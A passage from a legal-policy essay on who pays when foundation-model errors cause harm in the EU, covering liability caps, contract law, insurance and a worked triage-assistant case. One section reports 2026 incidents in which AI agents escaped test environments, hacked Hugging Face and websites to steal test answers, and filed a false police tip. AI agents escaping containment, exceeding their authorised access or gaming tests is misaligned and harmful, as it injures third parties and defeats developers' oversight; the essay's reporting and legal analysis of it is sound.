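A company that downloads a model has even fewer rights. Many developers use the Apache 2.0 licence, which supplies the model "as is" and excludes the developer's liability for damages unless the law requires it, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. Anyone who passes the model on may offer customers a warranty, but only at their own risk. Meta's licence for its Llama models also requires the user to indemnify Meta against any third party's claim arising from the use or distribution of the model.

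A cap based on fees would be zero here anyway, since the user pays no fees. Excluding liability seems fair when a volunteer or a university gives software away. German lawyers often compare a free licence to a gift, and under German law a giver is liable only for intent and gross negligence. The comparison is less convincing when a large company releases a model to draw customers to its paid services. None of this affects the patient, who never accepted the licence. If the developer supplied the model commercially, the patient can sue it under the directive despite the exclusion.

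### What the law does to these clauses

No contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person under the Product Liability Directive, so a hospital form that excludes liability for the software would not stop the patient from suing the software company. The directive restricts contracts between businesses much less. Its special rule on recourse waivers probably guarantees the waiver for small software makers in every member state and leaves other waivers to national law. A software company could still argue that waivers in favour of large developers are invalid, because the special rule would be pointless if any developer could rely on such a waiver.

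EU law on unfair terms mainly protects consumers. An exception is the Data Act, which since September 2025 has protected businesses against unfair terms that another business imposes on them, but only in clauses about data access, data use and related obligations. It does not cover a cap on liability for a wrong triage rating.

German law controls standard contract terms strictly. Under section 307 of the Civil Code, a standard term is void if it unreasonably disadvantages the other party, even when both are businesses. Section 309 prohibits terms that limit liability for gross negligence or for negligent injury to life, body or health. It formally protects consumers, but the Federal Court of Justice held in 2007 that terms breaching it are generally invalid between businesses too. For duties essential to the contract, a supplier can limit its liability for ordinary negligence, but not below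 the foreseeable damage typical of such a contract.

A cap of one year's fees would probably fail this test because it bears no relation to typical damage, and Anthropic's cap also makes no exception for injury or gross negligence. German courts strike out an excessive clause entirely instead of reducing it to what the law allows, which leaves the supplier liable without limit. The phrase "to the extent permitted by law", which all three developers use in some form, generally does not save the clause. A standard term that makes a customer indemnify the supplier regardless of fault is also usually void. These rules do not apply to terms the parties actually negotiated, but courts rarely accept that a term was negotiated.

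Germany's controls on standard contract terms will seldom protect German companies against the largest developers, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose Irish law for their European customers. EU rules let businesses choose the law of their contract, and a contract between a German software company and a developer's Irish subsidiary is international enough for that choice to override the German controls. Irish law generally lets a business exclude the implied duty of skill and care from a contract for services. Anthropic's customers must also take their disputes to a single arbitrator in Dublin.

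A German software company's standard terms with German hospitals fall under German law, which controls such terms strictly, so its cap on liability is probably void. If the company was careless, it may owe the hospital the full cost of re-examining the patients, but it can recover no more than a year's fees from the developer and would bear the rest itself.

French law disregards a contract clause that empties an essential obligation of its substance, but it can allow a cap on liability. In 2010 the Cour de cassation upheld a cap in a contract between the software company Oracle and the car parts maker Faurecia because the amount was not derisory.

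### Model clauses

The AI Office may publish voluntary terms for agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. These terms must be free to use, and the Office has to take the needs of particular sectors into account. Nothing obliges the Office to include a clause on who pays when a developer withholds a known limitation, and even if it included one, a small firm could not force a large developer to accept it.

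In March 2025, the Commission's network for public buyers updated its model clauses for buying AI, which come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. A public hospital could attach the full version to its purchase of the triage assistant. Even before the Act's own rules apply, the contract would then oblige the software company to manage risks, keep logs and supply documentation. The clauses leave liability to the main contract, and they bind only the software company, not the developer of the underlying model.

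### Zenner's argument and the reply

Kai Zenner, who runs Axel Voss's office in the European Parliament, sees these contracts as a central reason for new liability rules. Writing for CEPA in a personal capacity, he argues that the American and Chinese companies behind most models will use waivers to shift risk onto their users, who are often European. A start-up that adapts a model may have to accept terms that make it liable for harm the adapted model causes.

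The published terms largely support him. OpenAI's indemnity for customers' applications works almost exactly as he describes, although Anthropic's does not. But Mistral AI's clause is much like OpenAI's, so the practice has more to do with a supplier's bargaining power than its nationality.

In Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* (2025), Zenner proposes making everyone responsible in the chain jointly liable to the victim, assuming equal shares between them, and banning unfair contract terms. The equal shares and the ban depend on each other. With equal shares, the software company that paid the patient €3 million could claim €1.5 million from the developer without having to prove how much of the error came from the model. But without the ban, the developer could still rely on its cap and pay €60,000. If the law only banned unfair terms, the software company would be free of the cap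 but would still have to find out what went wrong inside the model.

In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that the AI Act make unfair terms unenforceable when a supplier imposed them on a small firm in a contract for parts of a high-risk system. The final Act left this out.

Bauer and Sisto make the opposite case in *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, which the Brussels think tank ECIPE published while the Product Liability Directive was still under negotiation. They point out that software makers often have no control over how customers build their code into products. In their view, contracts let companies that know different things divide the risk more fairly than a general rule would. The hospital and the software company chose to use a general model for emergencies, and the developer may not have known. If the hospital or the software company thinks the risk is too high,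 it can charge more, buy insurance or use another model.

This reply is most convincing about price. A developer charges roughly the same for a query about asthma as for one about a birthday card. If it had to pay the full cost of medical errors, it would have to raise prices for everybody or forbid medical use. The reply is less convincing about knowledge, because the software company can price a risk only if it knows how often the model fails, and the AI Act does not require developers to give customers their error rates. Choosing another model does not help much if every supplier offers a similar cap. ConductAtlas found clauses excluding indirect losses at 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks, though these include many companies that do not sell models. A cap therefore seems defensible for errors that the developer disclosed or could not have known about, but hard to defend for a weakness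 that it knew of and did not disclose.

### Insurance

Parliament's 2020 draft would have required operators of high-risk AI to carry insurance. No general EU rule does so today, so a software company depends on what insurers offer. For years most liability policies did not mention AI. If the triage assistant injured someone, the software company could claim under its ordinary policy, although the insurer might never have charged for that risk.

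Insurers began to close this gap in 2025. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest excludes claims for bodily injury and property damage as well as harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for some policies, including professional liability, that applies to almost any use of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that W. R. Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet. It is less clear how far insurers in Europe have followed.

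Insurers worry about base models because one flaw could lead to many claims at the same time. Ordinary liability insurance works because most customers have no accident in a given year, but an insurer that covers two hundred software companies may find that most of them use the same three models. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could pay for a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not for one developer's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

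Other insurers sell cover for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims over AI errors. It pays if the system does worse than when the insurer assessed it, for instance if a chatbot that used to be right 95% of the time falls to 85%. The policy is therefore better suited to a harmful update than to the asthma error, which was in the model from the start. If the first assessment had included too few asthma cases to reveal the error, the assistant would never appear to get worse.

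Liability policies commonly exclude obligations that a company has taken on by contract beyond what the law would impose, and the German insurers' model conditions contain such a rule. A software company that has to reimburse the developer under an indemnity may therefore not be covered by its insurer. Zenner plays down the cost of insurance by citing a Commission figure that 85% of products and services sold in the EU are already insured, but the figure does not show whether those policies cover AI.

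The best-known estimate of the new rules' cost comes from the Commission. According to Bauer and Sisto, the Commission expected liability premiums to rise by 25% on average because the revised Product Liability Directive covers stand-alone software, compensates more kinds of damage and makes claims easier to prove. With that increase, a company that pays €20,000 a year would pay €25,000, which is small beside a €3 million award. But the figure is a rough forecast, made before Parliament and the Council agreed on the final text, and it covers all affected companies, not just those that sell AI. Premiums will vary with a company's size, its range of products and the risks of their use. The effect on a small firm with one medical product could be much larger, or an insurer could refuse to cover it. Bauer and Sisto opposed the reform, but they fairly point out that an insurer can hardly assess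 the risks of general-purpose software without knowing how it will be used.

They also wanted to keep the €70 million limit that the old directive allowed countries to set, because a loss with a known maximum is easier to insure. The new directive has no limit. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that strict liability for companies that deploy AI agents would discourage the use of agents unless the companies can insure themselves. Insurers could price these risks better if they saw the developers' test results, but developers have no duty to share them.

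## Who pays under the rules of December 2026: a worked case

A single accident can lead to claims under product liability law, contract law and equality law. The following case uses round figures to show how those claims combine and how much of the loss the company that caused it ends up paying.

The triage assistant comes onto the market in March 2027, and a German hospital buys it for its emergency department. In June the developer updates the base model. The new version sometimes misreads doses written in the German style, which uses a point to separate thousands. A woman who injects a blood thinner falls and hits her head. Her medication sheet gives the daily dose as 15.000 units, meaning fifteen thousand, but the model reads it as fifteen. Fifteen units would not raise her risk of bleeding, so the assistant rates her as fit to wait. While she waits, a bleed inside her skull grows. She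 recovers after many months. Her injury costs €80,000, made up of €50,000 in lost income, €20,000 in treatment costs and the €10,000 a court would award for pain and suffering.

The hospital switches the assistant off and re-examines the patients whose medicines it has assessed since the update, which costs €200,000. The review shows that the updated assistant also ranked women below men with the same symptoms. One woman waited for hours as a result. She came to no harm but has a claim for €5,000. The losses total €285,000.

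The software company's contract caps its liability to the hospital at €100,000. The developer's contract caps its total liability to the software company at €30,000.

### What the calculation assumes

I assume that both caps are valid. This assumption matters most, and it is generous, because a German court would probably strike out the cap in the hospital's contract if it were a standard term. I therefore also assume that the hospital and the software company actually negotiated their cap, and that Irish law governs the developer's contract.

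The lower cap also covers recourse, so the software company cannot claim the patient's compensation from the developer on top of the €30,000. According to the notes to the German government's product liability bill, companies may give up recourse claims against each other as long as the injured person loses nothing, so they can presumably also limit those claims. The clause must still be worded broadly enough to include statutory claims.

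The hospital alone is liable for the discrimination. Even if its contract let it claim the €5,000 from the software company, it would get nothing more, because the cost of the repeated work already exceeds the cap.

The case also assumes that the update caused all the errors and that the hospital used the assistant with care. The software company had agreed to automatic updates of the model and had promised the hospital that the assistant would read doses correctly. Neither contract excludes the cost of repeated work, and the software company has not promised to indemnify the developer. Every party can pay what it owes. The sums leave out legal costs, interest and insurance. The last assumption is that the new directive is part of German law.

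### The payments, step by step

The injured patient sues the software company under the new product liability rules. The company cannot defend itself by showing that the March version read doses correctly, because it agreed to the update. According to the notes to the German bill, a court judges a product that its manufacturer still controls by the safety people could expect when the injury happened. The medication sheet and the assistant's log show the misread dose, which should be enough to prove the defect. A growing bleed is the kind of injury one would expect when a patient on a blood thinner waits too long, so the court can presume the causal link. The presumptions cover the injury but not the resulting costs, so the patient must still prove the amount of her losses. If her health insurer paid for the treatment, it takes over that part of the claim and the total stays the same. The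 software company pays €80,000, and neither cap affects her.

The hospital then has to rely on its contract to claim €200,000 for the repeated work. The software company pays €100,000, and the hospital bears the rest.

The second patient claims €5,000 from the hospital under equality law.

At this point the software company has paid €180,000, the hospital has lost €105,000, and the developer, whose update caused all these losses, has paid nothing.

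The software company now has a recourse claim against the developer for the €80,000 it paid the patient and a contract claim for the €100,000 it paid the hospital. According to the notes to the German bill, the loss should end up with the manufacturer best able to avoid the defect, which here is plainly the developer. But the companies' agreement takes precedence, so the software company recovers €30,000 of the €180,000 it has paid and bears the remaining €150,000 itself.

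| Harm | Who pays first | Who bears the loss | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's injury, €80,000 | Software company | Software company, less what it recovers from the developer | Product Liability Directive, then recourse within the €30,000 cap |
| Hospital's repeated work, €200,000 | Hospital, which gets €100,000 back from the software company | Hospital €100,000; software company the rest, less what it recovers from the developer | Contracts, with both caps |
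| Discriminatory ranking, €5,000 | Hospital | Hospital | Equality law |
| All three, €285,000 | | Developer €30,000; software company €150,000; hospital €105,000 | |

The developer bears about a tenth of the loss. If the software company had ten hospital customers with the same losses, the total would be €2.85 million. The software company would bear €1.77 million, and the developer would still owe it €30,000, about 1% of the total.

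### Changing one fact at a time

The next table gives the final shares when one fact changes and the rest of the case stays the same.

| Change | Patient | Hospital | Software company | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €105,000 | €150,000 | €30,000 |
| Patient collects from the developer | €0 | €105,000 | €70,000 | €110,000 |
| Developer's cap is void | €0 | €105,000 | €0 | €180,000 |
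| Software company's cap is void | €0 | €5,000 | €250,000 | €30,000 |
| Both caps are void | €0 | €5,000 | €0 | €280,000 |
| Hospital ignored a warning | €0 | €145,000 | €110,000 | €30,000 |
| Hospital adapted the assistant under its own name | €0 | €205,000 | €0 | €80,000 |
| Assistant marketed before 9 December 2026, and the patient's claims fail | €80,000 | €105,000 | €70,000 | €30,000 |
| Developer has no assets in the EU | €0 | €105,000 | €180,000 | €0 |

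### The patient sues the developer

The injured patient can sue the developer instead, but she has to prove that the model itself was defective. Her expert could run the same medication sheets through the old and updated versions of the model, if the court can get the old one from the developer. If she wins, she receives the same €80,000.

The cap limits what the developer owes the software company. Money the developer pays the patient does not count towards it, so the software company can still claim €30,000 of what it paid the hospital. The developer's share rises to €110,000.

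The developer would probably argue that the two companies had fixed its share at €30,000, whoever the patient sued, and that the software company must reimburse the rest. That reads too much into the clause, because a limit on one company's debts is not normally a promise by the other to pay them. An indemnity for claims over the customer's products, like those in OpenAI's and Mistral AI's terms, would be such a promise. With one in the contract, the software company would have to reimburse the €80,000, and the shares would be the same as in the original case. Without one, the division between the companies depends heavily on whom the patient sues, although it makes no difference to her.

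### A court strikes down a cap

If only the developer's cap is void, the software company can pass on everything it has paid, provided it shows that the update caused the defect and that the developer breached their contract. To recover the patient's €80,000, it has to show only that the update caused the defect. If the developer promised no particular quality and that exclusion survives, the software company recovers only the €80,000 and still bears the €100,000 it paid the hospital.

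The software company does worst when only its own cap is void. It then owes the hospital the full €200,000, and its share rises to €250,000. A German software company that sells to German hospitals on standard terms and buys its model under Irish law is in this position, so this version is probably more realistic than the original case.

With both caps void, the developer bears every loss except the €5,000 for discrimination. The hospital might be able to pass that amount up the supply chain too, if its contract covered it.

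### The hospital ignored a warning

Suppose the software company discovers the error two weeks after the update and tells the hospital to stop using the assistant for patients on medication. The IT department doesn't read the message, so the nurses keep using the assistant for another two weeks. During that time, it misreads the patient's dose.

The patient can still claim the full €80,000 from the software company, and she can now also sue the hospital for negligence. The software company can ask the hospital to contribute, but that right has to come from national law. The recourse rule in the EU directive applies only between businesses that are liable under the directive, and a hospital that merely uses the assistant is not liable under it.

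If a court divides the responsibility for the injury equally, the hospital contributes €40,000. If half of the repeated work was for patients who came after the warning, the hospital could have avoided that half, so its own claim falls from €200,000 to €100,000. The software company still pays it €100,000, because the cap would have limited the payment to that amount anyway. The hospital's carelessness therefore costs it only the €40,000 contribution, which raises its share to €145,000.

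An equal split is not certain. If the software company could have restored the old model within minutes but only sent a message, a court might leave it to bear most of the €80,000.

### The hospital adapted the assistant under its own name

In this version, the hospital has rewritten the assistant's rules for rating patients, without the software company's consent, and has introduced the result as its own system. The system still uses the developer's model and receives the June update.

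The patient can now treat the hospital as a manufacturer and claim €80,000 without proving that the hospital was careless. The hospital probably also loses its contract claim, since software companies rarely guarantee a version that somebody else has altered. In that case, it bears the €200,000 for the repeated work and the €5,000 for discrimination.

The hospital's best hope is a recourse claim against the developer. The two have no contract, so the €30,000 cap does not apply, and the hospital can in principle recover the whole €80,000. It has to prove that the update, rather than the hospital's own changes, caused the misreading, and it has to do so without the presumptions that help patients. If it cannot, it pays the entire €285,000.

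The hospital also has a possible defence, because the defect lies in how the model reads doses, which the hospital's changes did not affect. But the defence covers someone who counts as a manufacturer because of a modification, and the hospital may count as one simply because it presented the assistant under its own name. A court could then refuse the defence.

### The assistant was on the market before 9 December 2026

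If the software company had launched the assistant in October 2026, with the June update and the injury still in 2027, the old rules would apply unless the update was a substantial modification. If it was, the updated assistant would count as a new product from the day of the update, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

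The June update certainly increased the risk to patients. It is less clear whether it changed the assistant's performance in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment. A company that builds on someone else's model expects that model to change, and may have said so in its assessment. If the court nevertheless finds a substantial modification, the new rules apply and each party pays the same share as in the original case.

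If it does not, the patient depends on the old law, which may not cover software. Even if that law covers software, the company could correctly argue that the assistant had no defect when it was launched. She can still sue for negligence, where the manufacturer has to show that it was not at fault. According to the German government, courts there already use this route so regularly that the old law's €85 million ceiling for injuries and its €500 deductible for property damage hardly matter in practice. The software company would probably lose if it let the update through without testing it. If it had tested the update thoroughly, it might win, and the patient would then have to sue the developer for negligence. If she fails against both, she bears the €80,000 herself, and the software company's share falls to €70,000.

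### The developer has no assets in the EU

The patient still receives her €80,000 from the software company. The software company has a valid claim for €30,000 but would have to enforce it abroad, where the legal costs could easily exceed that sum. It might instead withhold €30,000 from its next payments for the model, if the contract allows this. The developer could respond by cutting off the company's access, which would stop the assistant from working. If the company gives up the claim, it bears €180,000.

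The patient could also sue the model's importer or the developer's authorised representative, but this is little help to the software company, which may itself be the importer. The company could seek recourse from the representative, but a court that divides the loss according to who caused it has little reason to make a firm pay when it only handles the developer's correspondence.

The patient's compensation is at risk if the software company also becomes insolvent, and a €180,000 bill could do that to a small firm. Article 8 of the EU directive allows countries to pay such victims from national compensation schemes, preferably without public money, but does not require them to set one up. If there is no scheme and no representative that can pay, the patient can only claim against the hospital, which used the assistant carefully and probably owes her nothing.

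## 2025 and 2026: the proposals to close the gap

In the worked case, the developer's update caused every loss, but the developer bore only about a tenth of the total. Most proposals for new EU rules would not change that directly. They aim to get the victim paid quickly and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal. It is the second study that Bertolini, an Italian law professor, wrote for Parliament's legal affairs committee. Parliament published it on 24 July 2025, after the Commission had announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive but before it formally did so.

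### Why the revised product rules may not be enough

Bertolini mainly objects that liability under the revised Product Liability Directive is strict only in name. Like Hacker, he thinks the test for a defect comes close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers also keep the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. The new presumptions help victims, but he finds the rule for cases that are excessively difficult to prove so vague that one judge might ask for little more than proof of damage and another might dismiss the same claim. Companies then couldn't predict what they would owe or insure against it efficiently.

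He also argues that a defect means a lack of safety, not poor performance. A hospital scanner that short-circuits and injures a patient is unsafe. Software that misses a lesion in the scan, in his view, only performs badly, and a court would have to stretch the directive to cover it. If he is right, the asthma patient's claim against the software company would be hard to win, because the triage assistant only rated him wrongly. But a smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire is plainly defective, and the same reasoning should apply to a program meant to recognise emergencies.

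The record of the 1985 directive is harder to dismiss. Victims seldom used it and rarely won, and most relied on national rules instead. Bertolini expects the same of the new directive, except perhaps in collective lawsuits that spread the costs. He made this forecast before the new rules had applied to any product, and he may underestimate the effect of the presumptions in countries whose courts did not already use something similar.

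### Why a weak law may be worse than none

Bertolini compares four options:

- withdraw the AI Liability Directive and put nothing in its place;
- adopt it as the Commission had drafted it;
- turn it into a fault rule for high-risk systems, with the burden of proof on the defendant;
- turn it into a strict liability rule for high-risk systems.

The Commission chose the first option. Bertolini expected that national courts and legislatures would then develop separate solutions, which would become harder to replace each year. Germany had already passed a law on automated driving in 2021, and Italy was preparing its AI law.

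He nevertheless ranked the second option below the first. Judges would have had to fit the Commission's presumption of causation into the fault rules of 27 countries. He thought claimants would have kept using national strict liability rules wherever they could. Once the EU had a directive, even a weak one, it would also have been harder to get a better one proposed. The history of product liability supports him, since the EU took 39 years to replace the 1985 directive. But the Commission had planned to reconsider strict liability five years after the draft took effect, and a directive in force would have produced some court cases to learn from.

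The third option adapts the fault rule from Parliament's 2020 draft but limits it to high-risk systems. The software company and the hospital would each have to show that they met their duties under the AI Act. The software company would find this difficult if its assistant underrated most asthma cases, because the Act requires appropriate accuracy. A hospital that had followed the instructions and monitored the ratings would still owe nothing.

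Bertolini prefers the fourth option, ideally as a regulation. A victim would have to prove only the damage and that a high-risk system caused it. Force majeure would excuse the defendant, and reckless behaviour by the victim might too. He opposes caps on compensation, because a limit of €2 million would be far too high for a smart-home device and far too low for a driverless car that injures several people. Each country would decide which kinds of loss to compensate, so a rejected job applicant could claim wherever national law recognised her loss. The rule would also cover damage to the AI system itself, which the Product Liability Directive excludes, according to Inside Privacy.

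### Who the operator is when the model is at fault

Under Bertolini's plan, the victim would sue a single operator, which would compensate the victim and could then seek recourse from others. The operator is the company that controls the system's operation and benefits from it. In practice, this is the last professional party to deal with the victim.

He rejects the joint liability in the 2020 draft because it helps only when the victim already knows which companies are liable. His example is a man with a bionic arm who drives off the road and dies. The man may have steered badly, the arm may have misread his nerve signals, or a technician may have maintained it poorly. If only one of these things happened, only the party responsible for it is liable, and the family may sue the wrong company. Naming one operator in advance would tell the family whom to sue. But they would still have to show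 that the arm caused the crash, and the man's own steering could remain just as likely an explanation. The rule works better in a hospital, which is responsible for both the assistant and the nurse.

When the flaw is in the base model, the operator is almost never the model's developer. The hospital would pay for mistakes made by the triage assistant, and the employer for those made by the recruitment tool. The developer would pay first only if it offered the model to the public itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

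Bertolini also offers a version that uses the AI Act's terms and makes both providers and deployers liable, each for its own activity. He prefers this version because it fits the Act. His rule concerns damage caused by a high-risk system, and the provider of the triage assistant is the software company, not the model's developer. A loosely drafted law might seem to cover the developer too, because the Act's definition of a provider includes companies that develop general-purpose models. The hospital was using the assistant when the patient came to harm, so it would probably still have to pay.

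Recourse is supposed to move the loss to whoever caused it. Bertolini expects an operator that has paid many similar claims to combine them and sue the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, a lawsuit that a single victim could seldom afford. The idea suits foundation models because their errors recur. However, only injured people and those who take over their rights can bring claims under the directive, and its recourse rule does not help a hospital that merely uses an AI assistant. A new law would therefore have to expressly transfer the patient's claim to the hospital.

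The contracts would also be an obstacle. In the worked case of the misread dose, the hospital would pay the patient's €80,000 and add it to its own €200,000 claim against the software company, whose liability to the hospital is capped at €100,000. The hospital would bear €185,000 instead of €105,000, the software company would bear €70,000, and the developer would still bear €30,000. If the law let the hospital use the patient's claim free of the cap, the shares would be the same as in the original case. Bertolini's rule would make it easier for the patient to get her money, but it would not make the developer pay more.

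He answers that operators can insure themselves and pass the premium on in their prices. This works for a company that sells a popular product, but a public emergency department cannot add the premium to its patients' bills.

### Harm outside the high-risk list

Bertolini's rule would apply only to systems in the AI Act's high-risk categories. He doubts that these categories measure danger consistently, but he accepts them because EU law already uses them. Since the Act leaves much of the classification to the provider, he would like an official procedure to confirm whether a system is high-risk. He opposes a milder rule for all other AI because the Act's definition of an AI system is so broad that it could include a smart toothbrush, and such a rule would gradually replace much of national liability law.

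His reasoning is sound as far as legislation goes, but one flaw in a base model can appear on both sides of the line. The same error about asthma might reach one man through the hospital's assistant and another through a general chatbot at home. The first would have a strict liability claim with very few defences, while the second would have to prove a defect or carelessness. The second man would at least know whom to sue if the chatbot's seller had also developed the model.

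*Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms*, a Tech Policy Press article by the German Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky and an assistant, makes a separate proposal for rules on the harm that conversations with AI can cause. It begins with a 17-year-old American who died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, and whose parents are suing OpenAI for negligence. It argues that Europe has no agreed way to judge responsibility in such cases. The revised Product Liability Directive does cover deaths, so a European family could bring a strict liability claim over a new product. But they would have difficulty persuading a court that a chatbot's replies can make it defective, because the directive's preamble excludes mere information.

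### Agents that broke out of their tests

In 2026 the debate turned to harm that AI can do before anyone buys it. In July, two OpenAI models got out of a closed testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to do so. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), the aim was to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their hacking skills fully, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

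eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) reports that Anthropic later disclosed similar cases, in which three of its models had broken into three websites during testing. One incident reached the EU when OpenAI's agents hacked Wikipedia in Germany during a spring breakout that went unreported at the time, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). Kahn's *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (2026) describes an incident that was not an attack, in which an Anthropic research agent began filling in American visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

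Hugging Face decided not to sue for the time being. By the end of September, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

American lawyers disagree about the right liability standard. Gabriel Weil, a law professor in Houston, notes that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, wants courts to use the American doctrine on ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with explosives, which remain risky even if everyone takes care. Under that doctrine, the person who carries out the activity pays regardless of fault. Others would require proof of negligence.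 The developers had not anticipated the July breakout, which might have been a defence then, but Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that it should now be easier to prove that a company could have foreseen such an incident.

### What European law offers the victims of a test

The law described so far assumes a chain that runs from a developer through a system provider to a deployer, such as a hospital or employer. In a test, the developer is the only one of these involved, and the hacked company has no contract with it.

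The revised Product Liability Directive would rarely help. It applies to products that a company has placed on the market or put into service, and a model under test is normally neither. A victim might argue that a developer puts an agent into service by using it in its own business, but a test is a poor example of such use. Even if that argument succeeded, companies could not claim under the directive. A private person could claim for destroyed or corrupted data, but not for data that an intruder only copied.

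The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and even where it applies, it gives victims no compensation. The abandoned directive would have let companies claim compensation, but its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, so a hacked company could not have used that rule to obtain the developer's test logs.

That leaves national fault law, under which the victim has to show that the developer was careless, for instance because it reduced the safeguards without strengthening the barriers around the test. The victim must first find out who attacked. Porcaro, citing Reuters, recounts that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and Hugging Face had by then called the FBI. A small European company might never learn which developer's agent had been on its servers.

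The expert group of 2019 had suggested that a company using autonomous technology for work it could have given to an employee should be liable for the technology as it would be for the employee. Applied to testing, this would remove the difference that Weil describes. But national laws on employers' liability differ. German law lets an employer escape liability by showing that it chose and supervised the employee carefully, while French law does not, so the EU would have to set its own standard to give victims equal protection.

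### Parliament's debate of October 2026

On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated global rules for AI, and much of the debate concerned liability within the EU. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive a big mistake and asked the Commission to bring it back. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that AI companies should be liable like other manufacturers. She asked for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

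The comparison with the charger is politically persuasive but misses the legal difficulty, because the revised directive already makes a chatbot's manufacturer liable for injuries, just as it does a charger's. Van Sparrentak's demand about testing is the new element, since it concerns victims whom neither the old proposal nor the new product rules would help much.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who helped lead Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, opposed new rules. She said the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook, and that Greens and Socialists were demanding more regulation while European developers fell behind American and Chinese ones. But the Act does not settle how victims are compensated. Brando Benifei, one of its lead negotiators, pointed out in an interview that a fine punishes the company without paying the victim. A better argument for waiting is that the revised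 product rules did not yet apply, so nobody knew how large the remaining gap would be.

Axel Voss, from the same political group as Kokalari, took a different view. He proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory tests before AI systems reach the market, a duty to report incidents, and liability requirements (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The duty to report would help victims of escaped agents most, because they need to know whom to sue. Tests before launch would not have prevented the breakouts, which happened during tests. An international agreement would also take years. Voss had tried a quicker route in 2025, when he and Benifei asked the Commission in a letter to include an updated AI liability directive in its next digital simplification package (Agence Europe, *MEPs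 Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive*).

Commissioner Jozef Síkela said in the debate that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council". He pointed to the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive as laws that already cover parts of the subject. Socialists and Greens together hold far fewer than half the seats in Parliament, and only the Commission can propose a new law.

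After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc (2026) recounts this from Politico's reporting in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, and adds that Altman had argued earlier that month that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm. The two positions are compatible, since a company can cause some harm and pay for it. But his framework is narrow. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not the asthma patient's case, and probably not the false tip to the police.

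By 5 December the Commission had responded with enforcement and had not announced a new liability proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said repeatedly at a summit in Dublin in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. These could end in fines, but the Act gives victims no share of a fine and no right to see the companies' answers.

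### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Much of the case for making developers pay rests on the principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm at the least cost. This principle is attractive when many deployers share the same model.

Suppose 500 companies build medical products on the same model, and the error about asthma will cost one in fifty of them €800,000 in claims. The expected loss is €16,000 per company, or €8 million in total. The developer could correct the error for €2 million, or each company could build its own filter for €20,000, at a total cost of €10 million.

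The correction is clearly worth making, but nobody has a reason to make it when contracts cap the developer's liability. A company will not spend €20,000 to avoid an expected loss of €16,000. A developer whose liability is capped at €30,000 per customer expects to pay ten customers €300,000 in total, far less than the correction would cost. It would correct the model if it had to bear the whole €8 million.

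Defenders of freedom of contract, such as Bauer and Sisto, could reply that the 500 companies should pay the developer to do it. That would cost each company €4,000, a quarter of its expected loss. In practice, each would be tempted to let the others pay, and most would not know that the error existed. The developer is also the most likely to find it.

If only 50 companies in the example sold medical products, however, their expected losses would total €800,000, less than the cost of the correction. A developer under strict liability would then leave the model as it was and pay the victims. Under a fault rule, the victims might get nothing, because a court could find that a careful developer would not have made the correction either.

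The developer is not always the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost. It may not know that anyone uses its model for triage, whereas the software company chose that use and can cheaply test the assistant on asthma cases. The hospital can tell its nurses to call a doctor whenever a patient can hardly speak, whatever the screen shows. If the developer paid for everything, the software company and the hospital would have less reason to take these precautions. This supports dividing the loss afterwards according to what each party could have done, but it does not justify capping the developer's share in advance with a limit that applies even where the developer knew of the error and told nobody.

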